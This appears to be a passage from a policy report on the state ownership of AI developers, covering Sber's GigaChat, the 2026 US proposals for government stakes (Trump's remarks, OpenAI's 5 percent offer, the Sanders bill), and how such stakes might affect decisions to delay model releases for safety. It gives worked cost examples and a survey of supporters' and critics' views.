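Sber opened GigaChat to invited testers in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yandex, a private competitor, put its own language model into its voice assistant a few weeks later. The close timing suggests that competition and excitement about ChatGPT mattered more than ownership. Sber released a second generation of GigaChat in March 2025 and published GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, a 702-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, that November.

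Starting with invited testers is cautious because it lets a developer find faults before millions of people encounter them. Private developers also do this, often because they lack the computing power to serve everyone at once.

Politicians have paid more attention to how Sber's models depict Russia. In late 2023 Sergei Mironov, the leader of a parliamentary party, asked prosecutors to examine Kandinsky, Sber's image generator. He objected that it produced flattering pictures for requests about Ukraine and ugly ones for requests about Russian-held Donbas. A complaint like this gives managers a strong reason to filter political content before a release. It could also delay a release, and the company might well attribute the delay to safety.

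Sber adopted principles for ethical AI in 2021, including that its systems should be reliable and under human control. Outsiders cannot learn from these principles which tests a particular model passed. As with the other companies, there is no widely known case of Sber delaying a GigaChat release over safety.

### Why an absence of delays proves little

None of these companies trains the world's most capable models. By the time China Telecom or Sber finishes a model, other developers have usually been selling stronger ones for months, and some of those are free to download. Delaying a release would therefore protect the public less than it would at the frontier, where a new model may have abilities that nobody has tested before. A careful manager could reasonably release Xing4.1-Preview after checks that would be inadequate for a more powerful system.

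Being behind may also increase the pressure to release models, because governments that want to catch up tend to celebrate each release as proof of progress. A company that was already ahead might find it easier to persuade its minister to wait.

The other difficulty is that outsiders rarely learn when a company first planned to release a model, so they cannot tell that it is late. Suppose a careful developer postpones one release in four because of a safety concern and discloses one in ten of those postponements. Over ten releases, there is a 78 percent chance that outsiders will hear of no postponements. They would also hear of none from a careless developer that never postpones anything, so the lack of announcements barely helps them tell the two apart.

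Better evidence would come from test results published with each model, the planned and actual release dates, and the name of the person who could have blocked the release. The owners could require all of this now. SASAC already counts its companies' datasets and industry models, and could easily add the number of models that failed a safety test.

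## The 2026 proposals for US government stakes in AI developers

American companies train the most capable AI models, and private investors own nearly all their shares. In June and July 2026, the president, a senator and a company each proposed that the US government own part of these companies. The smallest plan might pay each American a few dollars a year, while the largest would give a federal commission half the votes in every big AI company.

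### What each plan contains

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He thought people would like AI better if they profited from it. He gave no percentage, though supporters in the industry had talked of 1 to 5 percent. His claim that he was discussing a partnership with AI companies surprised some leading firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

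OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the value at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The government would pay nothing. Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same percentage of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join.

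Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a much larger plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. The bill would take half of each large AI company through a one-time tax paid in shares.

| | Trump's remarks | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Not stated | 5% | 50% |
| Votes | Not stated | Not reported | Half the votes, and seats on the board |
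| Holder | Not stated | A public wealth fund | A Treasury fund run by a seven-member commission |
| Use of the money | To benefit the public | Payments to households or shares in their savings accounts | Direct payments, health care, education and housing |
| Stated purpose | Share the gains and make AI more popular | Share the gains | Share the gains and give the public control |

The difference in scale is clearest per person. If the 5 percent stake in OpenAI paid out a twentieth of its value each year, every American would get about $6. Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay more than $1,000 a person at the same rate (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

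### How the Sanders bill would work

The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or large AI models. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. If the company later issued more shares, the Treasury would receive an equal number. A company like Google would have to separate its AI business from the rest.

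The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes that founders use to keep control. This could have an odd effect at Anthropic, where a trust meant to counterbalance investors elects directors through a special class of shares. The bill appears to give the government half of that class too.

The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the shares and name directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, but it lets the government's directors pursue them against the financial interests of the company and its other owners, who could not sue over it. Private investors in Petrobras have more protection, since its bylaws require the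 government to pay when it orders the company to act against its financial interests.

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but three features of the bill would make that harder than it sounds.

With half the votes on a company's board, the government could block a board decision but would need at least one more vote to pass one. If managers planned to launch a model, the government's directors could not order a delay without that extra vote. A tie would stop the launch only if the company's rules required the board to approve it.

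The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates competing companies. This is a normal protection for customers, but a court might treat a simultaneous delay at OpenAI and Anthropic as coordination. Developers often say they cannot wait because their rivals will not, and if the commission could slow only one company, that company's customers could move to another.

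The annual payout would also create commercial pressure. The bill sets it at 5 percent of the fund's market value and bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from dividends, which fast-growing AI developers rarely pay. To pay the fund 5 percent of the value of its OpenAI stake, OpenAI would have to distribute $42.6 billion a year, with $21.3 billion going to the fund and the same amount to other shareholders. Congress could choose to spend less, but it would then have to explain the smaller payments to voters.

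Those payments would also depend on share prices. If AI companies lost a tenth of their value for a year, each American would get about $100 less. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill's official summary, says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have no purchase price to lose, but the public would still notice a smaller payment.

### Dividends without votes, and votes without dividends

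Shleifer and Vishny's distinction between the right to a company's cash and the right to decide what it does applies to these proposals. A non-voting stake that pays dividends would give the state a reason to want more revenue but no power as an owner to stop a launch. A controlling stake would let the state set the release policy, whether it wanted more testing or an earlier launch.

The US government has recently taken a financial stake in one company and control rights in another. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) reports that the shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that at U.S. Steel the government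 instead has a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. That share gives it no claim on the profits.

A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releases. The government could then delay a model without losing any dividends, although a minister could still use the veto to bargain for something else. OpenAI's offer looks more like the Intel deal. Without special rights, the government's 5 percent of the votes would rarely decide anything.

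### What a delay would cost a 5 percent owner

The following example uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose the company delays a major model by three months for safety tests, which reduces its pre-tax profit by $4 billion. It pays federal tax at 21 percent and distributes half of its after-tax profit to shareholders. Investors also expect some customers to leave for good, so the shares lose 2 percent of their value.

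| Effect of the delay | Whole company | Government's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit after tax | $3.16 billion | $158 million |
| Lower dividends | $1.58 billion | $79 million |
| Lower share value | $17.04 billion | $852 million |

The rows should not be added together, because the fall in share value already includes the lost profit. An $852 million loss is roughly what the federal government spends in an hour. The Treasury would also lose $840 million in corporate tax, more than ten times the lost dividend, even if it owned no shares. The government already has a financial interest in a profitable AI company through corporate tax, and a 5 percent stake adds only modestly to it. If the company were still losing money, the delay would cost the Treasury little in either tax or dividends.

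A delay can also save money by preventing an accident. If releasing the model without the tests carries a 2 percent chance of an accident that destroys 60 percent of the company's value, avoiding that risk is worth 1.2 percent of the company, or $10.2 billion. That is less than the $17 billion the delay costs, so an investor who cares only about the value of the shares would favor releasing the model, whether the investor owns 5 percent of the company or 50 percent.

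A government should also count harm to people outside the company. If the accident would do them $100 billion of damage that the company never pays for, avoiding a 2 percent chance of it is worth $2 billion. The government gains from waiting as long as

$2 billion > stake × ($17.04 billion − $10.22 billion)

Waiting to release the model is the better choice for the government if its stake is below about 29 percent. With a 5 percent stake, it would lose a net $341 million on its shares by waiting but prevent $2 billion of expected harm, so it should wait. With 50 percent, it would lose $3.4 billion by waiting and does better financially by releasing the model. The cut-off would change with different assumptions, but a larger stake always gives the government more to lose from a delay that costs shareholders money.

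Officials may not give equal weight to a dollar in the fund and a dollar of public harm. Under Sanders's bill, the commissioners would have to promote public safety, and their financial goal would be solvency rather than the highest return. But an official who had promised voters a payment might care more about the fund than the bill requires.

### Supporters and critics

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built their models from humanity's books, art and conversations, so the public should share the wealth and decide how companies use the technology. He objects that a handful of billionaires now make those choices with almost no democratic input. He writes that voting shares and board seats would let the government block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also treat public ownership as a question of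 democracy in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They criticise the Trump administration for buying shares in companies with little or no public debate, but not for owning them.

In a June poll reported by Fortune (2026), about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund. The question described the fund as a source of savings and economic stability, so the answers may reflect the appeal of the money more than a wish to control model releases.

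The conflict of interest is the objection most relevant to safety. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in that decision. Altman had raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had reportedly warned him not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Norway avoids this conflict by having separate bodies hold Equinor's shares and inspect its safety.

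In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but expect government ownership to defeat them. They argue that a government that profits from AI companies would have reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI even where it is inappropriate. They cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. The comparison is limited because that fund mostly holds small stakes in foreign companies, whereas the senator's proposed commission would have half the votes and a legal duty to promote safety. Their warning about corporate influence on the government applies better to OpenAI's smaller offer.

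They would tax AI companies and separately fund public models. Their example is Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions. It performs worse than the leading American models, but its developers have no share price to protect. A public model on that scale could avoid the pressure to commercialize, but it would do little to slow OpenAI or Anthropic.

In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing, which would create a soft budget constraint. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out an AI company, but Congress could still bail one out with other money. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a political move to win favour. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the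 companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He was partly concerned about what Democrats might do with such stakes, Axios reported in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). This concern is serious for supporters too, because a stake outlasts the president who acquires it. Someone who trusts one administration to delay a dangerous model has to consider how the next might use the same votes.

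### Arguments for a single national project

Some writers have considered going further and putting frontier development under one government-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would eventually have to take charge of building superintelligence. He thought a secure lead over China would give the United States time to work on safety, while a close race would leave almost none.

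Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson were more doubtful in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), written for the research group Forethought. A merger would end the race between American companies, but it could also alarm China and intensify the international race. They were most worried about how much power a single project would concentrate.

A national project might face little pressure to sell products. It could keep its models secret and give them only to government agencies. But officials would probably still have deadlines for matching a foreign rival or delivering a system to the military. China's railway ministry hurried even though it had no rival operator. Both works rely on reasoning about a project that does not yet exist, so the record of older state monopolies is at least as useful a guide.

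### After July

Little is public about the White House's plans. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that no details had been released as of July. It also said companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, so a court would have to decide whether handing over half a company's shares counts as a tax. In October, Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

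The US government does not appear to have reached a deal for a stake in any frontier AI developer since then. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A deal before those sales would let new investors see the government's powers before they buy, whereas after a later deal they could complain that the rules had changed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Sanders's bill expires with the old Congress, so he would have to reintroduce it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Even OpenAI's modest offer would probably need an act of Congress, because the Intel deal relied on a chip-subsidy law. Trump and Sanders both like the idea of public shares, so a compromise is possible.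 They would probably agree more easily on dividends than on a commission that could overrule company boards.

### What the government has demanded without shares

The US government already influences AI releases without owning shares in the developers, so it had no dividends to lose when it slowed OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for most of that month. Tom's Hardware describes these controls as the first ever applied to an AI model instead of hardware. The government lifted them at the start of July.

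Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

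The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so it is weak evidence about whether officials would rush a public release. But it shows that a state can favour caution when a model goes to the public and still object to caution when its own agencies use one. The administration has also been willing to punish a developer for insisting on limits.

Anthropic was able to take the government to court. If the government had controlled the company, it could have replaced the directors or told them to drop the restrictions, and Anthropic might never have sued. Sanders's independent commission would make it harder for a president to give such an order, but one of its seats is reserved for someone representing public safety or national security. A minority stake without special rights would leave Anthropic's legal position much as it is now.

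### Anthropic's decision to wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows its developers' intended aims. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

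This is good evidence that a private developer can slow itself, even while preparing to sell shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit. This gave its board more freedom to slow down than a board that had to consider only investors' interests. The pause on releases is the more costly part because it holds back products the company could sell.

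The decision is also easy to reverse, since Anthropic judges for itself when its filters are good enough. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A government with the legal power to stop every developer at once could achieve far more than one careful company, without owning any developer.
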